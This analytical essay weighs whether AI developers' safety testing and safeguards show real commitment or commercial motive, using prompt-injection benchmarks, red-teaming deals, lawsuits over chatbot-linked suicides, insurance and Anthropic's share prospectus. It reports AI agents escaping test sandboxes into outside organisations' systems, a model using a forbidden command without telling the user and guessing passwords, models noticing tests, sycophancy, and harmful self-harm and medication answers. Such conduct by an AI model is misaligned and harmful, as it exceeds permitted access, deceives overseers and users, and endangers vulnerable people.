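In its launch post for Opus 4.5, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted in November 2025, Anthropic called the model "harder to trick with prompt injection than any other frontier model in the industry". A chart beside the claim compared how often attacks succeeded against Anthropic's models and its rivals'. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* explained that the figures came from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. Anthropic published a similar comparison for Opus 5 in July 2026, using a newer Gray Swan test.

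| Published | Model | Success on one attempt | Success within repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% (100 attempts) |
| November 2025 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 92.0% (100 attempts) |
| November 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 87.8% (100 attempts) |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% (15 attempts) |
| July 2026 | Meta's Muse Spark | not stated | 16.5% (15 attempts) |
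| July 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% (15 attempts) |

The two tests used different attacks, so the table doesn't measure progress from one year to the next. The July test also included an older Anthropic model, Opus 4.8, which attackers beat 5.5% of the time within 15 attempts. The improvement from 5.5% to 2.0% is therefore real, but smaller than the table suggests.

The comparison between companies is less exact. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards, but it tested its rivals' models through their public services, which may have had some. Any such safeguards would favor the rivals. Anthropic also warned that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was not directly comparable, because the contest that produced the attacks had used that model as a target.

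Results also vary widely with what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reported that an attack on a coding agent running Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the success rate rose to 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A developer that wanted only good publicity could have published the coding result alone.

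OpenAI published less than Anthropic. Its April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 covered prompt injection in a single section, on known attacks against connectors (links to other services), according to VentureBeat's comparison of the two companies' disclosures. Anthropic was ahead on this measure and had more to gain from publishing its results. Its cards do include some unfavorable results. In a browser test of 129 scenarios, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded 29.7% of the time with safeguards switched off. None succeeded with Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, and the product Anthropic tested never runs without some protection.

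Anthropic's Boris Cherny said that Opus 5's resistance to prompt injection excited him more than any of its capability scores (reposted by Willison, 2026). In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) considers prevention impossible in general but thinks developers are getting much better at blocking particular cases.

Competitors have since caught up. Gray Swan now runs a public tracker, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports from it that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest injection rate, at 2.3% across 15 attacks, with Claude models close behind. An open model from Nvidia had the highest, at 94.3%. Gray Swan says it pays for these public assessments itself and controls the conclusions, although it also supplies Anthropic with a testing tool. Google's improvement is what one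 would expect if resistance helps to sell agents, since a profit-seeking developer would then pay for it.

### What companies pay for AI security testing

Companies that don't claim an altruistic mission also buy red-teaming. In November 2026 the security vendor CrowdStrike announced that it would acquire Dreadnode, which runs more than 100 known attack methods against models and agents, and Fiddler, which monitors agents and records their decisions. CrowdStrike did not disclose the terms, but *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode* (Otto, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report of $95 million for Dreadnode and $400 million for Fiddler. George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, introduced a "kill switch" for agents and argued that companies will deploy more agents if they are sure they can stop them. He called safety "the bigger opportunity" compared with keeping intruders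 out.

AI developers are buying too. OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it would acquire Promptfoo, whose tools test AI applications for prompt injection, data leaks and other faults. It planned to build the tools into Frontier, its platform for companies that run agents, so the testing would become part of a product OpenAI sells.

Neither OpenAI nor Promptfoo disclosed the acquisition price. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Acquires Cybersecurity Startup Promptfoo To Boost AI Agent Security* (2026) put Promptfoo's value at about $85.5 million after a 2025 funding round, while CRN's *OpenAI Bets On AI Agent Security With Promptfoo Acquisition* cited an estimate of about $119 million from the data company PitchBook. Accounts of Promptfoo's customer base differ more. OpenAI claimed that over a quarter of the Fortune 500, or more than 125 companies, trusted the tools, but The Next Web's *The open-source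 AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* put the number at "30-plus".

This is still a small part of the security business. SecurityWeek tracked 426 mergers and acquisitions in 2025, of which 13 involved AI companies, up from eight the year before. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity M&A Round-Up* (2026) lists Google's $32 billion purchase of Wiz beside the Promptfoo deal, but the Wiz purchase was mainly about cloud security and is weak evidence of demand for red-teaming. The smaller deals are better evidence. CrowdStrike sells security software, and expected sales are enough to explain what it bought.

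Developers also use bug bounties, which pay outsiders for each flaw they find. Anthropic's earlier system cards gave results from a live bounty in which participants attacked its newest model, but in July 2026 it was still setting up the one for Opus 5. Bounties suit a company seeking profit, because it pays only for flaws that people find and can fix them before a customer loses money. A bounty for flaws that could hurt only people who aren't customers would be better evidence of commitment to safety.

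### Tests that no buyer asks for

Developers also test whether a model misbehaves when no one is attacking it, for instance by deceiving its users, sabotaging its work or hiding what it can do. For Opus 5, Anthropic had one AI system probe the model in about 3,200 simulated situations while another scored its behavior. Automated tools summarized about 1.5 million episodes from the last phase of training, and staff read hundreds of transcripts. Except where marked, the tests shared no tools or prompts with the training, so the model could not do well just because it had practised them.

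Some of what Anthropic published was unflattering. Opus 5 used a forbidden command to open a web page and did not tell the user. An early version that was accidentally logged out of a service tried to get back in by guessing common passwords.

Customers had shown little interest in alignment problems. Anthropic gave early versions of the model to staff and outside users, and these problems were not a major theme in either group's feedback. Both groups complained that the model was overconfident and made up data. Staff also found its tone condescending, and outside users said it sometimes did less than they had asked. Invented data is a form of deception, and Fiddler's software, which flags made-up answers, is evidence that companies will pay to catch it. Companies have much less reason to pay to find out whether a model would hide its abilities from Anthropic.

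OpenAI also gives these tests a lot of space. The alignment chapter of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) runs from page 20 to page 43 and includes outside evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and the testing organization Apollo Research. Prompt injection gets about two pages. If the card were only a sales document, it would probably give more space to prompt injection than to alignment.

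Page counts don't show how much a company spent, however. Anthropic describes the human effort behind the Opus 5 assessment as "many person-days of expert time", which is very little for a company that trains frontier models, though it leaves out the computing. A profit-seeking company could run a test that brings in no sales if the test were cheap enough and helped its reputation. Because no customer pays for these tests, they are better evidence of a developer's motives than injection resistance is, but how much better depends on costs that neither company has published.

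### After the test agents got out

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched the records of its own security tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported that Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) added milder cases, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and some of these cases involved US government sites. Both companies paused some of their training after the summer's incidents.

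Staying within bounds soon became a selling point. Anthropic's September launch post, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), mentioned it in the same sentence as resistance to prompt injection, and Anthropic had added test scenarios modelled on real incidents. The Italian outlet Punto Informatico picked this up in *Claude Opus 5.5 non attaccherà nessuna azienda* ("Claude Opus 5.5 will not attack any company"), which reported that Opus 5.5 tried to get around its instructions 85% less often than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

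Help Net Security's November article *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to limit what a program can reach. Anthropic set more than 1,800 tasks, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of the tasks, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports a similar decline on Anthropic's Siren test, from 25.8% for Mythos 5 to between 0.6% and 1.6% for the newest models. These rates do not estimate how often the models misbehave in daily use.

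Jake Kozloski, who runs the matchmaking company Keeper, had a Google model audit code that Claude had helped write, and announced that the model had found sabotage. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn't Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) reports that Anthropic rejects such claims. The audit is poor evidence about Claude because Kozloski's prompt was leading and told the Google model to check for sabotage by Claude. But it does suggest that at least one buyer may now care whether a model sabotages code.

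Headlines and one angry customer don't show how many contracts these tests won, and no developer has said. But the commercial return has very probably risen. In the worked model, only committed developers would run a testing programme that costs 100 and returns 20. If the incidents raised the return to 105 and the cost stayed the same, the programme would make a profit and every developer would run it, so outsiders would learn nothing from it about which developers were committed.

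The older tests are therefore more useful evidence. Anthropic was already testing its models for deception and sabotage before the incidents, when customers were not asking for it. It may have foreseen that businesses would give agents real power and want them tested, which would make the early work partly an investment. Still, the incidents surprised the companies whose agents caused them, so it is hard to believe that either company had counted on the publicity.

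The new demand does not extend to every aspect of safety. Businesses want agents that respect their limits, and a low escape rate is easy to advertise. Help Net Security also reported that Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted counterpart, Fable 5.2, more often voiced suspicion of being tested than any other recent Claude model, a finding that is harder to advertise. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes the models' behavior outside tests harder to predict, which also casts some doubt on the low escape rate.

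## Protections for young and distressed users under threat of lawsuits

Avoided liability is part of the commercial return on protecting young and distressed users. A business that loses data through an AI agent's error can switch to a competitor. Parents whose child died after months of conversations with a chatbot have no such leverage over the developer, but they can sue. Lawsuits make developers pay for part of such losses, so preventing the harm can save them money. These savings have probably grown a good deal since 2024.

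### Learned Hand's rule

The American judge Learned Hand set out the basic reasoning in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge with nobody aboard had broken loose in New York harbor and sunk. To decide whether the owner should have kept someone on it, Hand compared the burden of doing so (B) with the probability that the barge would break away (P) multiplied by the loss if it did (L). An owner who skips a precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L.

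Suppose a safeguard for distressed users costs $4 million a year. Without it, there is a one in four chance each year of a death that it would have prevented, and the loss from such a death is $20 million. The expected loss is $5 million a year, which is more than the safeguard costs, so Hand's rule requires it.

A profit-seeking developer compares the $4 million with what it expects to pay, which may be much less than the harm. Some families never sue, and others can't prove that the chatbot caused the death. If only half of such deaths led to full payment, the developer would expect to pay $2.5 million a year and would save money by leaving the safeguard out. At that rate, damages would have to exceed $32 million per paid claim for the safeguard to save it money.

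Whether a developer owes damages also depends on the legal standard. A developer that took reasonable care owes nothing under negligence law, but under strict product liability it can still owe damages if its product was defective. The two standards differ less in disputes about design, where many courts ask whether a safer design was practical, a question close to Hand's. But strict liability generally makes it easier for families to win, so developers have a reason to argue that a chatbot isn't a product.

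### The suits against Character.AI

Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company in federal court in Florida over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She also sued Google and Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, whom Google had rehired. On the day she sued, Character.AI announced a pop-up that directed users who mentioned self-harm to a crisis line, along with changes to its model for minors.

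In May 2025 the judge, Anne Conway, let most of Garcia's claims proceed and treated the app as a product for the claims about its design. That October, Character.AI announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chats with its characters.

The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026. AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026) lists cases in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas. The Florida court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Other developers learned from the settlement that these claims can cost money, but the parties did not announce the amount, so outsiders still had no figure for L.

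### The suits against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, that April. According to Fortune (2025), they alleged that OpenAI's systems detected how serious his conversations were but did not end them, because the company put engagement first. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports a related allegation that OpenAI blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use the same technology for conversations about self-harm. If that is true, it is consistent with OpenAI guarding most carefully against the people most likely to sue it. OpenAI denied responsibility and blamed Adam's misuse of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

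On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI described its safeguards in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). The company said it had trained its models since early 2023 not to give self-harm instructions and to direct suicidal users to professional help. It also admitted that this training could weaken during long conversations. ChatGPT might suggest a crisis line when a user first mentioned suicide but give a harmful answer many messages later. OpenAI promised to add parental controls soon.

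OpenAI released the controls on 29 September. They work only when a parent and a teenager both agree to link their accounts (Reuters, *OpenAI launches parental controls in ChatGPT*, 2025). In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating users' ages from their accounts and applying extra protections to those it judged to be under 18, whether or not a parent was involved. In August it introduced a separate version of ChatGPT for teenagers (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026).

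Meanwhile, the number of lawsuits grew, and in February 2026 a judge ordered 12 California cases to be coordinated, including the Raines'. OpenAI supported coordination, but the Raines opposed it. In their petition, included in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the plaintiffs blamed ChatGPT's memory of intimate details, its humanlike manner, its constant availability and its sycophancy (its habit of agreeing with users and flattering them).

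By December there were 33 coordinated suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central question was still whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service. OpenAI had also asked a Florida federal court to dismiss suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Judge Richard Seeborg had refused to dismiss or pause a separate federal suit over a murder and suicide in Connecticut in favor of the California proceedings. This procedural ruling did not decide who was to blame.

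State governments have also sued OpenAI, starting with Florida in June 2026 and followed by eight more states on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly accuse the company of calling its products safe when they were harmful. Among other things, the states cite an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. If the states win, a developer will have to pay for safety claims it doesn't live up to. Such claims would then tie the developer's hands, in Quek's sense, and become more believable.

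### Safeguards and lawsuits by date

| Date | Lawsuits, hearings and inquiries | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI | Character.AI announces crisis pop-up and changes for minors |
| 26 August 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI | OpenAI promises parental controls |
| 11–16 September 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission questions seven chatbot companies; Garcia and Matthew Raine testify in the Senate | OpenAI announces plans for age prediction on the day of the hearing |
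| 29 September 2025 | | OpenAI launches parental controls |
| October–November 2025 | Senators propose banning AI companions for minors; seven more suits against OpenAI | OpenAI reports better answers to distressed users; Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors |
| January 2026 | Character.AI and Google agree to settle | OpenAI launches age prediction |
| June–August 2026 | Florida sues OpenAI; 42 state attorneys general subpoena it | OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens |
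| 14 October 2026 | Eight more states sue OpenAI | |

Some of these dates are too close to be coincidences. OpenAI said in its August 2025 post that it had planned to publish more after its next major update, but that recent cases persuaded it to write sooner. A week later, Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported a 120-day plan for further improvements. Public pressure clearly affected when OpenAI announced its safeguards, and probably affected when it finished them.

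It is harder to tell whether OpenAI would have built these protections without the pressure. OpenAI released parental controls 34 days after the Raines sued. That is a short time to design, build and test a feature for a product that size, so some of the work may have started earlier. The timing of later safeguards is even less informative, because once a new suit, hearing or subpoena arrives every month or two, almost any safeguard will follow one by a few weeks.

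A company that added protections before it was sued may still have had a legal motive, because after Garcia sued in October 2024, every chatbot company could see that it might be next. OpenAI's training from early 2023 predates her suit, which makes it somewhat better evidence of concern for users, but a profit-seeking developer would have done the same to protect its brand.

A developer can also learn of a fault from a complaint. A safety-committed developer would then fix it quickly because it cares about users, and a profit-seeking one would fix it just as quickly to avoid the next lawsuit. The two differ in how they respond to a danger they know about before anyone has sued. According to Tech Justice Law, which represents the Raine family, the family's lawyers expected to show that OpenAI's safety team had objected to the release of GPT-4o, the model Adam used. Florida alleges that OpenAI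 squeezed the model's safety evaluation into one week to beat a Google launch. These are plaintiffs' claims, but internal records could confirm or refute them. If OpenAI already knew about the danger, the lawsuits added only a financial reason to act, and its later safeguards would be weak evidence of commitment to safety.

How a safeguard is designed can reveal more about a developer's motives than when it was introduced. Parental controls that a teenager has to accept will leave out many teenagers, including some of those most at risk, and OpenAI will lose few users over them. Age prediction reaches more teenagers, but it also has a commercial use, because a developer that can identify children can sell a less restricted product to everyone else. Reuters' *OpenAI introduces global age prediction feature on ChatGPT to identify minor accounts* (2026) noted that the company was preparing to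 allow adult content. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) mentioned that knowing users' ages would let the company "treat adults like adults".

Neither measure prevented the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, in April 2026. His parents allege that 23 days before he died, he asked ChatGPT about ending his life, and that it alerted nobody even though it had his age. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that they are seeking damages and stronger safeguards for minors.

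### OpenAI's figures on distressed users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated how many users were in distress and how much the latest update to GPT-5 had improved the answers they received. More than 170 clinicians had helped by writing ideal answers, rating responses and advising on policy. The table gives the main results.

| Possible problem | Share of weekly users | Fall in poor answers in real use | Fall in poor answers compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | Score on OpenAI's automated test, before and after |
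|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 0.15% | about 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

The shares are small, but OpenAI claimed that ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025, according to the plaintiffs' petition. On that basis, 0.15% is over a million people each week, and 0.07% is about 490,000. The groups overlap. OpenAI also warned that such rare conversations are hard to count, because a detector sensitive enough to find most of them also flags many harmless ones.

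The improvement is probably real but may be smaller than the 65% to 80% in OpenAI's headline. In August, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 gave at least 25% fewer poor answers in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. A further 65% cut would bring the total reduction to about 74%. In the mental health conversations that the clinicians judged, poor answers fell by only 39%. Those conversations were especially difficult, which may explain much of the gap, and the clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI itself defined a good answer and measured the improvement in real use, and it did not publish how often the model still failed there.

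Even so, publishing the figures carried some legal risk. In the Connecticut case, Seeborg noted that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks a defendant knew about, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports. OpenAI has now put on record that it knows how many of its users may be suicidal. A company concerned only with its defense might have kept quiet, or it might have published the figures because it judged that evidence of improvement would help it more in court.

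### What a less agreeable chatbot costs

In April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update that made GPT-4o so sycophantic that it praised bad ideas and encouraged users' delusions. The company withdrew the update about a week later. In a post that May, it explained that training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the part of the training that kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had thought the model's behavior seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users in a trial liked it.

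The withdrawal came four months before the Raines sued, so their lawsuit can't explain it. Widespread mockery is a more likely reason, and a profit-seeking developer would respond to that too. The user trial is more informative, since it shows that users can prefer a model that is worse for them.

The *New York Times* reported in November 2025 that users in the trial had also been more likely to return to the flattering version each day. The same report said that in October Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, warned OpenAI's staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. This is the clearest sign that safer answers reduced engagement, although competition from other chatbots was also growing and the report did not separate the two effects.

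In the earlier example, the safeguard cost $4 million and prevented an expected loss of $5 million. If it also drove away customers worth $3 million, it would cost the developer $7 million in total. A developer seeking only profit would not install it, even if it had to pay in full for every death. A developer that did install it would give up $2 million, which would be evidence of commitment unless a better reputation was worth that much. The cost to society would be less than $7 million, because customers who move to another chatbot still get most of what they wanted.

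OpenAI's handling of GPT-4o suggests that such losses influenced its decisions. The company replaced the model with GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying customers within days when many complained. It removed GPT-4o from the consumer version of ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, more than five months after the Raines sued. Wan Bowen, a 31-year-old with epilepsy, had died the day before. Her parents allege that GPT-4o gave her a schedule for stopping her medication, according to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*.

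There were reasons other than money to keep GPT-4o. Some users were deeply attached to it, and removing it suddenly could have hurt vulnerable people. OpenAI was also redirecting some sensitive conversations to safer models by then. But its clinicians had found that GPT-4o gave more bad answers than its replacement, so it is hard to describe keeping it on sale as putting safety first.

Character.AI accepted a more obvious loss when it ended open-ended chat for minors. Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said less than 10% of users reported being under 18, and many of them had presumably come for that feature. But by then the company faced several lawsuits, a federal inquiry and a Senate bill that would have banned such products for minors. Ending the feature for minors may well have cost the company less than keeping those users.

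Government penalties can also make a safeguard worthwhile when private lawsuits don't. A New Mexico jury found that Meta had committed 75,000 violations, which came to $375 million at $5,000 each. A later order added $567 million to address the harm. Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per willful violation from OpenAI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. At that maximum, 75,000 violations would cost $750 million. Meta's case was about social media, so it is only a rough guide to what a chatbot company might pay.

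### How insurers price the risk

Insurance can weaken or strengthen the effect of liability. If an insurer charges a developer $6 million a year whatever it does, the developer saves nothing by paying $4 million for a safeguard. But if the safeguard lowers the premium from $6 million to $1 million, the developer saves more than the safeguard costs and will buy it. To price this way, the insurer must check that the safeguard exists and know roughly how well it works.

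Many insurers don't think they can estimate the risk well enough yet. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. Verisk, which writes standard terms for much of the industry, made optional exclusions for generative AI available from January 2026. These changes mainly affect businesses that use AI. A bank whose policy no longer covers its chatbot has a reason to demand that its supplier provide safer models or agree to cover the bank's losses.

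Developers themselves have trouble getting enough insurance. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of coverage for new AI risks, although one of its sources put the amount much lower. New Mexico's two awards against Meta total $942 million, more than three times the higher figure. A developer with that much coverage would pay most of a similar award itself, so it still has an incentive to prevent the harm, unless the harm is too large for any firm to pay for.

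Some insurers sell policies specifically for AI. Armilla, a company working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, began offering one in 2025 that pays for certain legal claims if a model performs worse than it did when Armilla assessed it. The insurer must therefore measure performance before setting a price. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company links insurance to certification through AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that requires independent audits and repeated testing. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 is broader. It covers how a company manages AI but doesn't certify that any particular model is safe.

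A certificate that lowers premiums or helps win contracts is worth buying for profit alone, so buying one reveals little about a developer's motives. It could be more useful if insurers published the discount they give for a safeguard, because outsiders would then have an independent estimate of the liability it avoids, which developers seldom disclose. A developer that spent $4 million on a safeguard and received a $1 million discount would have to recover the other $3 million through customers or a better reputation, or bear the loss.

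## Anthropic's safety reputation among business and government customers

An insurer's discount for a safeguard would put a price on avoided liability. Safety probably brings developers more money through sales than through avoided liability, though they seldom publish how much. But a company that offers shares to the American public must describe its customers, its revenue and the ways it could lose both, and investors can sue it over misleading statements. Anthropic made such disclosures in the autumn of 2026. No other large developer has tied its name so closely to safety, so its disclosures are a good place to look for evidence of what a reputation for safety earns.

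### The share prospectus

The main document is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October. The company added third-quarter results in an amendment on 2 November, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), the offering raised $81.3 billion, more than any before it, at $83 a share.

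Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires it to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and a public purpose it chooses. Its chosen purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* reported 42 uses of the term "Company Purpose" in 318 pages and compared it to Google's old motto, "Don't be evil". Seven years after Google's own listing, American regulators charged Google with deceiving users about their privacy.

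The prospectus also shows that Anthropic could quickly lose revenue if customers stopped trusting it. Many customers have no long-term contract and can stop spending at any time, and the five largest supply about a quarter of its revenue. Anthropic therefore has to protect its reputation, whatever its founders believe.

Anthropic's sales are large enough that even a slight effect of reputation on them is worth a lot. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports revenue of $33.24 billion for the first nine months of 2026. If the company owed 1% of that to its safety reputation, the reputation brought in $332 million. If half of that was left after the cost of serving those customers, Anthropic could have spent $166 million on safety over the nine months without giving up any profit.

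Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company wanted to sound as normal as possible, and so played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay real costs for safety. Anthropic has a reason to stress a different part of the truth to each audience, because investors like to hear that safety earns money, while regulators and worried recruits are more impressed if it costs money. The threat of a lawsuit keeps its revenue figures accurate, but is a much weaker check on claims about why customers buy, which are hard to disprove.

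Anthropic also warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Such a warning is very unusual in a share offering, but it is weak evidence of sincerity. Investors find it harder to sue over a disclosed risk, so a careful lawyer might include the warning even if the company thought the danger remote.

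On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, promised to take as long as necessary to make sure Anthropic's systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote, in a message quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The share structure makes this promise easier to keep because ordinary shareholders can't force the company to put profit first. The seven founders together hold 50.1% of the vote, and a trust with no financial stake elects four of the seven directors. But the founders could still change their minds, and Mowshowitz reads the rules as allowing founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

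### What Amodei means by "synergies"

Jeremy Kahn interviewed Anthropic's founders for *Fortune* a year before the listing (*Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, 2025). They had left OpenAI partly because they thought it put commercial products ahead of safety. Amodei told Kahn they started Anthropic without knowing how or when it would make money, and later found "synergies" between their safety work and the models businesses wanted. "Businesses value trust and reliability," he said.

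If Amodei remembers correctly that the founders expected little commercial return at the start, their early safety work is good evidence of commitment. But he was describing events from about five years earlier, and his account makes him look good. The founders' statements to their first investors would be better evidence, since investors usually ask how a company will make money.

The synergies between safety and profit depend partly on who the customers are. Amodei argued that companies selling to consumers tend to end up selling advertising, which rewards them for making addictive products. Businesses, by contrast, pay for work. A developer that cared about safety might sell to businesses to avoid having to choose between safety and profit, and it would then behave much like a profit-seeking developer in the same market. Choosing businesses would be evidence of concern for safety if consumers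 had looked more profitable at the time, but a small company also had good commercial reasons not to compete with ChatGPT for them.

Customers can mean several things by safety. Kate Jensen, a former head of sales at Anthropic, told Kahn that many customers prefer Claude because they trust it to work. They want to know whether it makes things up and whether it does what they asked, which most software companies would call quality. Kahn also lists outputs that customers want to prevent, among them company secrets, hate speech and instructions for a biological weapon. Of these three, only company secrets and hate speech would hurt a bank directly, so a bank's praise for Claude's safety is weak evidence that it would pay for protection against weapon instructions.

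### Why companies choose Claude

Kahn cites a survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that put Anthropic's share of the business market at about a third in 2025, compared with 25% for OpenAI and about 20% for Google. Menlo owns shares in Anthropic, and OpenAI disputed the numbers. Figures the two companies gave their investors that summer showed a narrower lead, with $3.1 billion in API revenue for Anthropic and $2.9 billion for OpenAI. Surveys by Amazon or Google would need the same caution as Menlo's, because each company holds a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion and sells Claude through its cloud service.

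Market shares don't explain why companies buy, but some of Kahn's interviews do.

| Company | Reason for using Claude |
|---|---|
| Salesforce | its own customers, especially in finance and health care, thought Claude more secure |
| Figma | better at generating code |
| IBM | works well with IBM's code, including old languages such as COBOL |
| Novo Nordisk | cut the time to compile clinical trial reports from 12–15 weeks to 10–15 minutes |
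| Microsoft | better at handling Excel and PowerPoint |

Only Salesforce gave security as the reason. Five companies in a magazine article are not a representative sample, but Kahn also thought Claude was winning business customers largely because it did their work, particularly coding, better than its rivals did.

Security could matter more than these answers suggest. A bank might rule out every model that fails its security review, then buy the one that codes best among those that pass. If it chose Anthropic's model, it would probably name coding as its reason, even though Anthropic could not have made the sale without passing the review. A survey question about the main reason would miss this. A better survey would have buyers choose between hypothetical models that differ in price, coding ability and security record, so that researchers could estimate how much buyers value each.

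Anthropic's growth figures also suggest that performance drives customers' spending. In the amended prospectus, the company reported net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. Its total revenue over twelve months had grown about thirteenfold, so by a rough calculation nine thirteenths of it, or about 70%, came from companies that were already customers the year before. A reputation for safety can help win a contract, but more capable coding agents are a more natural explanation for a ninefold increase in a customer's spending. Trust may have helped too, since a company that has watched an agent behave well for six months may give it more to do.

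Anthropic named another cause in its prospectus, which describes individual users as a "powerful top-of-funnel engine", as quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. These users try Claude on their own and then press their employers to buy it. Some may have picked Claude for its safety, but the passage is about people who found it useful.

### Do customers pay more for safety?

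When Kahn wrote, Claude cost considerably more than competing models, and most businesses were willing to pay extra for even a slight gain in accuracy. Anthropic still charges high prices for its best models. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) gives the price of Fable 5.1 as $10 per million input tokens (words or parts of words) and $50 per million output tokens. Fable 5 cost the same in June.

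Better performance alone could justify such a premium. Suppose a task costs $10 with Claude and $7 with a rival, and a failed task costs the customer $80 to repair. If Claude fails 5% of the time and the rival 10%, the average full cost per task is $14 with Claude and $15 with the rival. The customer saves $1 per task by choosing Claude, even if the two models are equally safe.

Suppose the rival improves until it also fails only 5% of the time. Its full cost drops to $11, and safety would have to be worth $3 a task to keep the customer with Claude. If a serious data leak costs $10,000, Claude would have to prevent three leaks in every 10,000 tasks. A company whose agents constantly read mail from strangers might expect that much benefit, but one that uses Claude only to write code in a closed system probably wouldn't.

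The third quarter of 2026 was a partial test of this. Anthropic had just published results in which Opus 5 resisted prompt injection much better than its main rivals' models, so it kept its lead in security even as its lead in performance weakened. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic struggled against OpenAI that quarter, partly because users disliked several of its Opus models and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% over the quarter, down from 144% in the one before. If customers had been buying mainly for safety, weaker models should have hurt growth less. But growth of 144% in a quarter could hardly have lasted anyway, and Anthropic had also made its best model harder for its most security-conscious customers to buy.

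### Thirty days of stored prompts

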